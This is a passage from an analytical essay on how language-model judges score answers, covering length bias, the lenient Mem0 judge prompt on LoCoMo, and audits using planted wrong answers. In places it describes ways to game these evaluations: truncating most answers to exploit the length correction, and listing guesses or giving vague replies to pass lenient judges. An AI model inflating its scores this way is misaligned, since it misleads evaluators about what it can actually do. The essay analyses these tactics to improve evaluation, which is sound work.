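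The correction also lets a developer cheat by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones at full length. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. They now penalise large values of φ when fitting the regression, which lowers the corrected rate to 12.2%.

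A simpler method calculates the win rate separately for instructions where the model's answer was longer and where it was shorter, then averages the two. This method is much easier to cheat. The same trick gained 40.8 points, presumably because the few good full-length answers then count for half the score. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference limited the gain to 3.6 points, but left scores more sensitive to the brief and detailed prompts than the regression did.

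### The same correction for human votes

Length also affects human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B to logistic(β_A − β_B). In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and for counts of headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With the added terms, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

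Li and colleagues divide the length difference by the combined length of the two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, with a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both pairs alike, because each differs by 20 tokens. The relative measure seems better for short answers, where 20 extra tokens can double the length.

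A correction fitted on one task may be wrong for another. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that the site went back to ranking search models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in chat.

Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark in which a model judge compares pairs of answers, also includes a length term in its scoring. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this term to re-score models trained to control their length, without changing any answers or verdicts. The paper's own training method still beat two competing methods after the correction, so its lead did not come from longer answers alone.

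### Making the answers equally long

The alternative is to remove the length difference before the judge sees the answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, did this with 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four open-weight models summarised each article. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, which gave 2,400 verdicts per judge.

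With the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.25. Some of that preference was probably justified, because a summary that is far too short must leave out a good deal. The target length was 10% of the article, and the median first draft from one model, GLM-4.5-Air, had only 23% of the target word count.

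Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise their summaries until each was within 10% of the target length. A program counted the words and told the model only how far off it was. The revisions were necessary because models are bad at hitting a word count. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120b to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. After revision, all but four of the 800 summaries were within 10%.

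| | First drafts | Length-controlled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary wins | about 74% | about 57% |
| Correlation of length difference with verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.16 |
| Average length of winner minus loser | 13–14 words | about 1 word |

The longer summary's win rate fell from 24 points above an even split to 7 points above. The correlation with length fell by only about a third, so some association remains even among summaries of almost the same length. Zarei and colleagues attribute the remaining preferences mainly to content, which is plausible but hard to check because they collected no human labels.

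Matching the lengths did not make the verdicts reliable. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. At least one of the two verdicts on each of these pairs must be wrong. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

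To reduce this, Zarei and colleagues let the judge call a tie and had it write an analysis of each summary before comparing them on four criteria. Together these steps cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout, compared with judging on the four criteria alone. But judging on the criteria alone was usually less consistent than simply asking which summary was better. Compared with that simple question, the full method reduced disagreement in seven of the eight combinations but raised it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Much of the new consistency came from ties, and the judge named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

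Another drawback of rewriting in a benchmark is that the judge no longer sees the answer the system would have given a user. Hu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the model's answer unchanged and choosing a baseline answer of similar length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting all answers to a fixed length. This is simple but risky, because a cut can remove content the judge should reward, and the judges in Soumik's test nearly always marked down cut-off answers.

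### Instructing or training the judge

The same guide recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length and consider the quality of the information. Adding this instruction takes almost no effort, but the guide gives no measurements of its effect, and there is reason to doubt that an instruction is enough.

Part of that reason comes from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, pairs answers to questions about images. The questions have known answers, so the labels don't depend on human taste. In one test, a bare correct answer such as "Final Answer: X" is paired with a long chain of reasoning that reaches the wrong answer. Three specialised judges, told to put the most accurate answer first, chose the correct one only 4% to 6% of the time.

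These questions were hard, and none of the models that generated answers had produced a correct chain of reasoning for them. A judge that can't solve a problem has some reason to trust the answer that shows its work, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does show that instructing a judge to prefer accuracy has little effect when the judge can't tell which answer is accurate.

When both answers contained reasoning, the chat version of GPT-5 chose correctly in 76.9% of pairs where the longer answer was right and 42.2% of pairs where the shorter one was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller gap, at 74.5% and 61.2%. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate when the shorter answer was right (65.2%) than when the longer one was (52.0%).

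Training is more promising. M-JudgeBench generated about 13,000 training pairs in which length did not predict correctness. Some paired a short correct answer with a long wrong one, some paired a long correct answer with a short wrong one, and the rest paired answers of similar length. The long correct answers matter because a judge trained only on pairs where the shorter answer wins could learn to prefer short answers.

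| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy on the length-bias tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| 142,000 ordinary preference pairs | 26.2% |
| The same, plus the 13,000 new pairs | 34.2% |
| Ordinary pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mix that included the new pairs | 44.5% |

Ordinary preference data barely helped, even in large amounts. The third row is the best evidence that the new pairs help, because only the data changed. The last row also switches to reinforcement learning, and there was no comparable run without the new pairs, so some of the gain may come from the training method. The judge's scores on two other benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

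Even the best result is below the 50% expected from guessing, because the tests include the bare answers that judges nearly always reject. The training pairs also resemble the test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on pairs that differ more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether length bias comes from the training data, and its results suggest that the choice of training pairs matters more than their number.

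### The objection that longer answers deserve to win

Longer answers often win because they contain more useful information, and all of these methods except training on verified answers take away some of the credit for it. The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval has no measure of usefulness. If a model writes more on questions it knows more about, φ captures part of the effect of that knowledge, and setting the length term to zero removes it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Chatbot Arena, where explaining the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

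*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the preference for better documents could be due to length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them. The better document was almost always longer. For 300 of these comparisons, the model then rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the better one by about the original difference in length. When the same lawyers judged the pairs again, the share preferring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

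Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

L is half the difference between the two lines, or 13.3 points, and Q is the remainder, 7.0 points. At equal length, the better document would win 57.0% of the time. About two-thirds of its original 20-point lead is therefore associated with length, although the 95% interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

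Some of the 13.3 points may reflect a real improvement rather than bias, because the model may have filled the extra space with useful legal analysis. In that case, the lawyers were right to change their minds, and a length correction would understate the longer document's quality. Yang and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A length-controlled score estimates which model gives the better answer in the same space. A model still gets credit for fitting more useful content into 200 words, but not for writing 400. This comparison is appropriate if anyone can get longer answers just by asking, as Dubois and colleagues did with their prompts, but not if the task needs 400 words and one model stopped at 200.

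There is also some evidence that AlpacaEval's length correction removes more bias than deserved credit. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters like long answers too, so a correction that mostly removed deserved credit should have lowered the correlation. But the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and agreement on model rankings is weak evidence about judgments of individual answers.

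I'd therefore want a benchmark to publish both the raw and the length-corrected scores. If two models swap places after the correction, readers know that the ranking depends on how much they value length, and they can read the answers to see what the extra words contain.

### Why equal length does not help with a missing fact

The replies "You brought back a shell necklace" and "You brought back a lovely souvenir" both answer the question about the trip to Hawaii in six words, so the length term is zero and the correction does not change the judge's verdict. If both systems give a vague answer like the second, one can still win the comparison, and no adjustment to the win rate will show that neither recalled the necklace.

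Judges are least reliable when comparing content, even when length is equal. Zarei and colleagues let judges declare ties and had them write an analysis, but swapping the order of the two summaries still changed the judges' verdicts on informativeness, meaning how much of the article's important information a summary keeps, in a median of 42.7% of comparisons, compared with 4.0% for fluency. Zou and colleagues found a related weakness in judging answers about images. Judges were more than 65% accurate on a benchmark where people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, but accuracy fell to just above chance when Zou and colleagues raised that share to half.

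In reference-based grading, the judge grades one answer at a time, so there is no length difference between competing answers to remove. Even a judge with no length bias can fail to detect that the requested fact is missing.

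## Why vague answers pass when there is a reference answer

Suppose a memory system answers the Hawaii question with "You brought back a lovely souvenir", and the reference answer is "a shell necklace". The judge should mark this vague reply wrong. Whether it does depends on its instructions, the labels it can choose from, how well it distinguishes mentioning the right topic from stating the right fact, and what else the reply contains.

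### A sentence that lost its examples

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) published a judge prompt that several later LoCoMo papers have reused. The prompt uses the Hawaii question as its example and tells the judge that the generated answer may be much longer than the reference. It then tells the judge to be generous and count an answer as correct as long as it "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

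The souvenir reply touches on the topic of what the user brought back from Hawaii, so a judge that took the sentence literally would accept it. The judge would also accept the non-committal reply about how much a thing from Hawaii can mean to people.

Chhikara and colleagues adapted their prompt from *MemGPT* (2023), a paper on an earlier memory system, where the same sentence had a narrower meaning. There, six labelled replies to the Hawaii question follow it:

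| Sample reply, in summary | Label |
|---|---|
| Lots of things, including the shell necklace | correct |
| A surfboard, a mug, the necklace and some coasters | correct |
| "That cute necklace" | correct |
| Lots of things, including a mug | wrong |
| A surfboard, a mug and some coasters | wrong |
| An apology for not remembering | wrong |

The reply about the mug is wrong even though it is on the topic of what the speaker got in Hawaii. Every correct reply mentions the necklace. Given these examples, "topic" has to mean the thing named in the reference answer. The examples also show that "a necklace" is specific enough, since "that cute necklace" counts as correct without mentioning the shells.

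The Mem0 version keeps the sentence but has none of the six examples, which leaves "topic" ambiguous. An earlier line says the reference answer includes "the referenced topic", which suggests that the topic is still the necklace. But in ordinary English the topic is the trip or the shopping, and nothing else in the prompt rules out that reading. The claim that losing the examples made judges more lenient is an inference from the wording. Giving one judge the same vague replies with and without the examples would test it directly.

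Chhikara and colleagues describe their judge as assessing factual accuracy, relevance, completeness and contextual appropriateness, but the prompt doesn't mention any of these. They also ran the judge ten times for each system and reported the average and standard deviation. Repetition is a good check on random variation, but it can't detect leniency, because a judge could wrongly accept the souvenir reply in all ten runs.

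### Reuse through 2026

Other papers reused the wording with little change. *D-Mem* (2026) reproduced the prompt in March under Mem0's name. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) used it in April, and *DimMem* (2026) used a lightly edited version in May. In November, *MGMem* (2026) applied it to every method in its comparison.

The same month, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used it with a much newer model in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*. GPT-6 Luna built the memories and answered the LoCoMo questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, marked the answers. Their prompt contains the sentence about the topic unchanged. They credit it to LightMem, another memory system, so the citation no longer leads directly to Mem0, let alone to the examples in *MemGPT*.

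Chhikara and colleagues wanted a judge more capable than the models it marked, but here the judge is less capable. A less capable judge isn't necessarily more lenient. Fu and colleagues scored their system with two judges on BEAM-1M, a benchmark with much longer histories and a different scoring scheme. Its pass rate was 69.29% with GPT-4o-mini and 84.14% with the newer GPT-6 Sol. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically calibrate the judges against human judgments, so we can't tell from these figures which judge was more accurate.

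Copying an established prompt makes scores from different papers easier to compare. Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) point out in *Synthius-Mem* that such comparisons are nearly impossible when one memory paper uses a generous judge, another a five-point scale and a third an unpublished prompt. They want every paper to use one fixed prompt, judge model and rubric. Reusing the Mem0 prompt would help standardize the prompt, but it also repeats that prompt's ambiguity in every paper that uses it.

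### LongMemEval's rule on incomplete answers

Wu and colleagues wrote separate judge prompts for different types of question in LongMemEval. For most types, the judge must answer "no" if the reply "only contains a subset of the information required by the answer". The souvenir reply fails this test because it contains, at most, the information that the user brought something home.

Wu and colleagues are also lenient, but in specific ways. On questions about time, the judge accepts a count that is off by one, such as 19 days where the reference has 18. On most question types, it also accepts a reply that contains all the intermediate steps without the final result, so a reply that listed the user's two doctor's appointments could pass without giving the number two. Under both rules, a system can pass despite a slip or omission in the last step of working out an answer, but it still needs to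 have recalled the facts.

The rule about subsets doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The prompt for questions about facts that have changed omits it. Under the prompt for questions about the user's preferences, a reply doesn't have to reflect every point in the description of a good answer, as long as it recalls and uses the user's personal information correctly. A reply that correctly uses one minor preference but misses the main one might pass.

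As with the Mem0 prompt, the likely effect of the rule is an inference from its wording. Comparing LoCoMo scores with LongMemEval scores wouldn't test that inference, because the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and conversations.

### Two labels and no half marks

The Mem0 prompt requires the judge to choose between "CORRECT" and "WRONG". The souvenir reply fits neither label well, and an instruction to be generous favours "CORRECT".

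LongMemEval's judge also has only two labels, yes and no, but its rule about subsets favours marking partial answers "no". A judge with two labels can therefore still be strict. But having only two labels forces a decision on every borderline reply, which makes the rest of the prompt matter more.

Fu and colleagues' results on BEAM-100K, a version of BEAM with shorter histories, give an idea of how much rounding can add to a score. The judge gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and these marks are averaged for each question. Fu and colleagues report both the overall average and a pass rate, which counts every question with an average of at least 0.5 as a full pass. Both scores use the same marks, so they differ only because of the rounding. All eight systems scored higher on the pass rate, by between 2.8 and 7.5 points, and two of them swapped places. A model that read the whole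 history was slightly ahead of A-Mem on average marks, 50.92 to 50.51, but slightly behind on the pass rate, 55.25% to 55.75%.

Readers of a score may also never see the problems a judge noted in an answer. The Mem0 prompt first instructs the judge to give a one-sentence explanation and a label, then ends with an instruction to return just the label in a machine-readable format. *MGMem* uses a program that keeps only the label. A judge could write that the reply mentions a souvenir but not the necklace and still return "CORRECT", and the published result would not include that comment.

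### When a shared topic looks like agreement

Even with a neutral prompt, a judge could mark a vague reply as correct because it doesn't conflict with the reference. If the reference answer is that the user got "a shell necklace", a judge that mainly looks for contradictions will reject "a shell bracelet" but accept "a souvenir". To reject both, it has to check whether the reply by itself would tell the user what they got.

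Any reply that repeats the question's words shares a topic with the reference, even if the system's store is empty.

There is good evidence that judges don't always apply the topic sentence literally. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini used the prompt with that sentence and still rejected 39.9% of A-Mem's LoCoMo answers and 43.8% of the answers from MemoryOS, another memory system. Some of these may have been abstentions, but it's hard to believe that GPT-6 Luna abstained or answered off topic on about two questions in five. The judge was probably rejecting many on-topic answers that had the wrong facts.

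Judges don't reliably reject vague answers. In one test with planted wrong answers, a judge accepted 62.81% of the vague ones. This result alone doesn't show how much of this was due to the prompt and how much to the judge's own tendency to treat a shared topic as agreement. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the answers fixed and change only the prompt.

### What extra length can do

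A reference-based judge has no rival answer to compare, but a long reply still has more chances to include the right words.

Suppose the store contains four things that the user might have got in Hawaii, and the system can't tell which is right. If it names one, it has a 25% chance of naming the necklace. If it names two, the chance is 50%, and if it names all four, it is certain to include the necklace. A judge that accepts any reply containing the reference answer will therefore reward the system for listing everything, even though the system still can't tell which item is right.

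The reply in *MemGPT*'s examples that lists a surfboard, mug, necklace and coasters shows why judges can't simply reject lists. The speaker may well have brought home all four, which would make the reply correct and more complete than the reference. If the speaker brought home only the necklace, the other three items are made up. The judge can't tell which is true, because the text is the same in both cases. LongMemEval's rule about subsets doesn't help, because it covers replies that leave information out, and this one adds information.

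Facts that change over time raise a similar problem. For these questions, Wu and colleagues have the judge accept a reply that mentions old information, "as long as the updated answer is the required answer". In one example from Hindsight's published results, the question is where Rachel moved after her recent relocation, and the reference answer is "the suburbs". The 48-word reply puts Rachel in the suburbs, then explains that the user had earlier mentioned an apartment in Chicago and later corrected this. The judge was right to mark it correct, because a reader can tell which address is current.

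Suppose the reply had been "Rachel moved to an apartment in Chicago and to the suburbs." It contains the same two places but doesn't tell the user where Rachel lives now, so it should fail for the same reason as "a shell necklace, or maybe a mug". A judge that only checks whether the updated value appears in the reply would pass it.

How much this matters depends on how a system writes. Chhikara and colleagues told Mem0 to answer in no more than five or six words, which leaves little room to list several candidate answers. Fu and colleagues gave their judge complete, unedited answers. The advantage of long replies follows from the grading rules, but its size is an open question. Researchers could measure it by lengthening replies that lack the fact, without adding any candidate answers, and checking whether the judge accepts them more often. They could also add wrong candidates to correct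 replies to test whether judges notice that a system hasn't committed to one answer.

### A car accident and a break from pottery

In the *Synthius-Mem* paper, Gadzhiev and Kislov argue that token F1 is unfit for memory tests, using an example that is hard even for people to mark. The LoCoMo question is "What setback did Melanie face in October 2023?", and the reference answer is "She got hurt and had to take a break from pottery." Their system, speaking as Melanie, described being in "a serious car accident during a family road trip to the Grand Canyon". Gadzhiev and Kislov's own verdict, as distinct from the judge's label, is that this is factually correct, because they think both answers describe the same injury.

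Other researchers' records of the conversation suggest that the accident and Melanie's injury were separate events. *Amory* (2026) shows what its system, which organises memories into storylines, stored about the same two speakers. The system recorded the accident as her son's, under a family road trip to the Grand Canyon, and put Melanie's pottery in a separate storyline. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) traces the trip to the conversation's eighteenth session and has Melanie's children there with her. Neither entry mentions an injury to Melanie. Both are notes that a model made from the dialogue, so the evidence is indirect, but most likely the son had the accident and Melanie got hurt on another occasion, which would make the reply specific and wrong.

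Even if Gadzhiev and Kislov are right that the accident caused the injury, the reply doesn't mention that Melanie got hurt or that she stopped doing pottery, which are the two facts in the reference. It would fail under LongMemEval's rule about subsets. It would pass under the sentence about topic in the Mem0 prompt, because a car accident in October is on the topic of a setback in October.

A judge that can't see the conversation is unlikely to work this out. Accidents often cause injuries, so the judge could easily connect the two answers, as Gadzhiev and Kislov did themselves.

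Their other example is much easier. The question asks what pets Melanie has, and the reference is "Two cats and a dog". The system replied, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." A judge should accept this reply because it is correct. Token F1 does separate the two cases quite well. If articles are ignored, the pets reply scores 50 and the accident reply about 7.

Gadzhiev and Kislov's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rejected some vague answers, as a judge should. For example, it marked wrong some answers that gave a month where the question needed an exact date. Their system deliberately discards incidental details, such as the exact name of a restaurant, so it will often have stored the topic of a question but not the fact the question asks for. Its score therefore depends heavily on how the judge treats vague replies. It scored 98.64% on central facts about a person and 57.66%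 on peripheral details, which means the judge rejected over 40% of its answers about peripheral details.

### Which parts of the generosity are needed

There is a strong case for a lenient judge, because a judge that penalized every extra or different word would repeat token F1's mistakes of rejecting correct paraphrases and penalizing explanations. Users probably want to hear that Rachel's address changed, and when.

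But the Mem0 prompt is generous in several distinct ways, and they don't carry the same risk:

| What the prompt allows | A correct reply it protects | A wrong reply it could admit |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer answers | The pets with their names | A list of guesses that includes the right one |
| Different date formats | "7 May" for "May 7th" | None |
| Relative dates and the same "time period" | "Last Tuesday" for the date of that Tuesday | "In May" for 7 May |
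| Any answer on the same topic | "A necklace made of shells" | "A souvenir" |

The allowance for different date formats is harmless, but the one for relative dates is riskier than it looks because the prompt has no slot for the date of the conversation. Unless that date appears in the question or the reply, the judge can't work out which day "last Tuesday" was and has to accept it without checking. Mem0 itself didn't need this allowance much, since Chhikara and colleagues told it to convert relative dates into exact ones.

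A judge has to allow longer answers, and this is risky only when a reply contains several candidate answers. A further rule could require the reply to give one final answer when the question has only one.

The sentence about topic is the part of the prompt that lets the souvenir answer pass. But apart from the rules on dates, it is also the only sentence that allows for correct paraphrases, and about four-fifths of the usual LoCoMo questions are not in the temporal category. Deleting it without a replacement could lead the judge to reject a correct paraphrase such as "a necklace made of shells".

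The rule for dates in the same prompt allows different wording without letting vague answers pass. The judge must also be generous under this rule, but the reply has to refer to the same date or period as the reference. A similar rule for the Hawaii question would accept any description of a shell necklace and reject "a lovely souvenir".

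## Testing a judge with planted wrong answers

A judge's false acceptance rate is hard to measure on real answers, because somebody first has to find out which are wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by planting answers that are wrong in a known way and counting how many the judge accepts. The count depends on the planted answers as much as on the judge and its prompt, so readers need to know how the tester wrote those answers.

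### The LoCoMo audit

The acceptance rate of 62.81% in the previous section comes from Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026). The auditors generated wrong answers to all 1,540 of the usual LoCoMo questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark them against the reference answers, using the judge settings and prompts from published evaluations. The original benchmark used token F1, as Panda points out in *TWIST* (2026), and later papers on memory systems added the judge. The audit therefore tests the later method, including its generous prompt.

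The auditors report on two kinds of wrong answer. Specific ones contained an error such as a wrong name or date, and the judge accepted about 11% of them. Vague ones identified the right topic but missed every specific detail, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them, almost six times the rate for specific errors.

The Penfield Labs post includes no sample answers. For the Hawaii question, its descriptions would fit "a shell bracelet" and "a souvenir", but its description of a vague answer would also fit the non-committal reply about how much a thing from Hawaii can mean to people. A judge might treat "a souvenir" and the non-committal reply quite differently, and a single rate for both can't show whether it does.

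They also don't state in the post how many times the judge marked each answer, but the acceptance rate of 62.81% rules out some possibilities. If the judge had marked all 1,540 answers once, 967 acceptances would give 62.79% and 968 would give 62.86%, so one complete run can't produce 62.81%. Two complete runs can't either, but three can, with 2,902 acceptances out of 4,620, and so can many larger numbers of runs. There may instead have been a single run in which a few answers got no usable mark.

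Missing or unreadable verdicts can distort this kind of test. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) takes parts of its LoCoMo judge prompt from Mem0 and another memory system, EverMemOS. It scores a badly formatted verdict or a failed request as zero, the same as a verdict of "wrong". In a test with planted wrong answers, that rule would count every technical failure as a correct rejection and make the judge look stricter than it is.

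The difference between the two acceptance rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the judge and the questions were the same. GPT-4o-mini evidently compared names and dates with the reference, but it accepted many answers that contained no such details. We would expect this from a judge that mainly looks for contradictions. The vague answers may also have differed from the specific ones in length or style, which Penfield Labs don't discuss in the post.

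They report no results for correct answers in unfamiliar wording either. Such results would distinguish a judge that is merely too lenient, accepting every correct paraphrase and 63% of the vague answers, from a useless one that accepts 63% of everything. The people who checked a judge's marks on real LoCoMo answers for *LazyMem* (2026) found many cases of the opposite error, in which the judge had rejected a correct answer.

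Citations often omit the distinction between vague and specific errors. *DolphinBench* (2026) limits the result to one judge configuration, which accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers on a related topic. Penfield Labs' own headline gives the rate as "up to 63%" of intentionally wrong answers, and Panda drops the "up to". No single rate applies to all wrong answers, because the rate depends on the mix of vague and specific errors. The judge would accept about 37% of planted answers if half were vague and half had specific errors, but about 16% if nine in ten had specific errors and the rest were vague.

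The auditors have a commercial interest in the subject. Penfield (2026) describes its product as persistent memory for AI assistants, and G2's *Penfield Memory* page lists a free trial and a Pro plan. The company discloses that it works on a memory project in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system*, its critique of a different project's benchmark claims. Other makers of memory systems advertise their LoCoMo scores, so Penfield stands to gain if people stop trusting those scores. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, and Penfield Labs says it has published the scripts.

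### Ninety-nine wrong reference answers

The audit also found errors in the answer key. Penfield Labs counted 99 reference answers among the 1,540, or 6.4%, that were wrong in a way that could change a score. They give three examples:

- One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". The conversation itself has only the words "this beauty" and an image caption, "a red sports car". The model of the car appears only in a search phrase that an annotator used to find a stock photo, which no memory system gets to see.
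- A speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday. The reference answer gives the date of the Sunday, so a system that works out the date correctly contradicts it.
- In 24 questions, the benchmark attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

Annotators for *LazyMem* independently found 19 wrong reference answers in a set of 314 LoCoMo questions, or about 6%, which gives the estimate some support. The errors also carry over to LoCoMo-Plus, which adds a new type of question but keeps all 1,540 of the old ones unchanged.

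Penfield Labs concludes that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%, and in the later critique it calls a score of 100% "mathematically excluded". This would be true if the judge enforced every reference answer strictly, but the audit's result suggests that it doesn't. A system with a perfect memory of the conversation would answer "a red sports car", which is vague compared with the reference answer, "Ferrari 488 GTB". This judge passes most vague answers, so it will sometimes mark a correct reply as correct by accident, even though the reference answer is wrong. A system can also earn the point by making the same mistake as the answer key.

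The wrong reference answers also make the 62.81% slightly uncertain, because it is unclear what the planted answers to those 99 questions got wrong. The judge's acceptance rate on the other 1,441 questions would be about 60% if it accepted all 99 of those planted answers, and about 67% if it accepted none of them.

### Is 63% a margin of error?

Penfield Labs write that when a judge accepts 63% of intentionally wrong answers, "score differences below that threshold ...". Taken literally, this would mean that even a 60-point difference, such as between a system that scored 90% and one that scored 30%, could not be interpreted.

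The 63% acceptance rate applies only to answers that are vague in the way the planted ones were, and a system may give few of those, so the rate is not a margin of error. Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions, and the judge accepts every correct answer, 63% of the vague ones and 11% of the specific wrong ones.

| System | Correct | Vague | Specific and wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
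| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 78.5 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 69.6 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 5 | 82.6 |

A leads B by 8.9 points, far less than 63 but close to the true difference of 10. The judge's leniency raises both scores by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels out. But C, which recalls no more than B, scores 13 points higher than B and overtakes A because it gives vague answers where B gives specific wrong ones.

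*Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of memory designs, uses the same judge for all of them so that shared error cancels out of the comparison. This works for A and B but not for B and C, because two systems benefit equally from leniency towards vague answers only if their answers are equally vague. *Ground Truth First* also has a judge from a different model family mark everything again, which is a useful check as long as that judge is not lenient in the same way.

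Penfield Labs' conclusion should take into account how vague each system's answers are. On a 100-question test, replacing one specific wrong answer with a vague one raises the expected score by about half a point (0.63 − 0.11 = 0.52). A system would need about 19 more vague wrong answers than its rival to gain a 10-point lead this way, which is possible, but readers who looked at the answers would notice. A one-point lead would take only about two more, too few for readers to notice. The audit is therefore a serious problem for close rankings, but much less so for large gaps.

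Every system faces the same 99 questions with wrong reference answers (6.4% of the total), so these errors distort a comparison only to the extent that the systems respond to them differently. Penfield Labs also call the errors a "noise floor" that makes small differences impossible to interpret. But the auditors list the questions, so anyone with the individual marks can leave them out and compare systems on the remaining 1,441.

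### The decoys in TWIST

Panda designed *TWIST*, a proposed set of benchmarks for memory systems, partly in response to the audit. The September 2026 draft requires researchers to report, next to every score that relies on a judge, how well that judge rejects decoys, which are planted wrong answers that sound plausible.

The decoys are in a part of the benchmark about facts that change. A conversation states a fact and later replaces it with another, and the system has to give the current one or, for some questions, both in the right order. For each question, a program uses these facts to write one decoy in each of four classes. Panda describes the templates but doesn't include finished decoys, so the examples below are invented. They are about Rachel, who moved from Chicago to the suburbs.

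| Class of decoy | How it is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale as current | It gives the old fact as the current one. | "Rachel lives in an apartment in Chicago." |
| Perturbed detail | It changes one critical detail of the current fact. | "Rachel has moved to the coast." |
| Fluent non-answer | It restates the question, hedges and commits to nothing. | "Where Rachel is living now may well depend on how her plans have worked out." |
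| Unordered both states | It gives both facts but not their order. | "Rachel has lived in the suburbs and in Chicago." |

The unordered decoys are used only for questions that ask for the history. The program shuffles all the decoys with correct answers, and the judge marks them with no indication of which are which.

A judge qualifies only if it rejects at least 95% of the decoys in every class. Checking each class matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the classes were equally large, a judge could accept one in five stale answers, the mistake this part of *TWIST* is meant to detect, and still reject 95% of the decoys overall by rejecting everything else. Penfield's *Proposal* for a new memory benchmark also uses a 95% threshold, but applies it to intentionally wrong answers as a whole, so such a judge would score exactly at that threshold.

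Panda's September draft reports no rejection rates, so it doesn't show whether any judge from the GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini families can meet the threshold. Rates for these judges are due in the second version. Like Penfield, Panda has a product to sell. The draft acknowledges that *TWIST* comes from MindTwin, whose memory system is built around the abilities the benchmark measures.

The protocol has no class for coarse answers such as "souvenir". On ordinary recall questions, a judge could therefore reject every fluent non-answer and still accept every coarse one.

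The other gap is that if the correct answers repeat the wording of the reference answers, even exact match would get a perfect score.

### Building a set of planted answers

To fill both gaps, a tester could write a set of replies to each question. The set below is for the Hawaii question, and every reply in it has eleven words.

| Class | Planted reply | Right mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | "You came home from Hawaii with a necklace made of shells." | correct |
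| Specific and wrong | "You came home from Hawaii with a bracelet made of shells." | wrong |
| Coarse | "You came home from Hawaii with a souvenir of your trip." | wrong |
| Non-committal | "What people bring home from Hawaii can mean a great deal." | wrong |
| List of guesses | "You brought home a shell necklace, a mug or a surfboard." | wrong |
| Abstention | "I have no record of what you brought home from Hawaii." | wrong |

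The types of planted error should match the ways the tested systems fail. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses 2,092 explanations from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with one planted error of four possible types, and 523 items per type. One type adds a plausible but unsupported claim, and another removes hedging so that the answer claims too much. Because each item has only one error, each acceptance shows which error the judge missed, and the equal numbers make the miss rates for all four types about equally precise. A memory test needs different types, because memory systems often lose details or return outdated ones.

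Replies in every class have to be the same length, or a tester can't tell whether a judge is lenient towards vague answers or long ones. Adding a second version of each reply, padded to, say, forty words, would let the same test measure length bias within each class.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses a test set of 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions. The judge checks each answer for ten claims. Each claim has a distractor, a sentence of similar length that asserts something else on the same narrow topic. On the 180 scored answers, the judge got 85 of 1,800 verdicts wrong (4.72%). It credited answers with an average of 0.46 claims too many, or about 83 in total, so nearly all of its errors must have been false acceptances.

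An earlier version of that test set was easier, and the ratings of judges from the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with its labels. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the judge is good or that the planted errors are obvious, so a company could make its judge look strict by planting crude errors.

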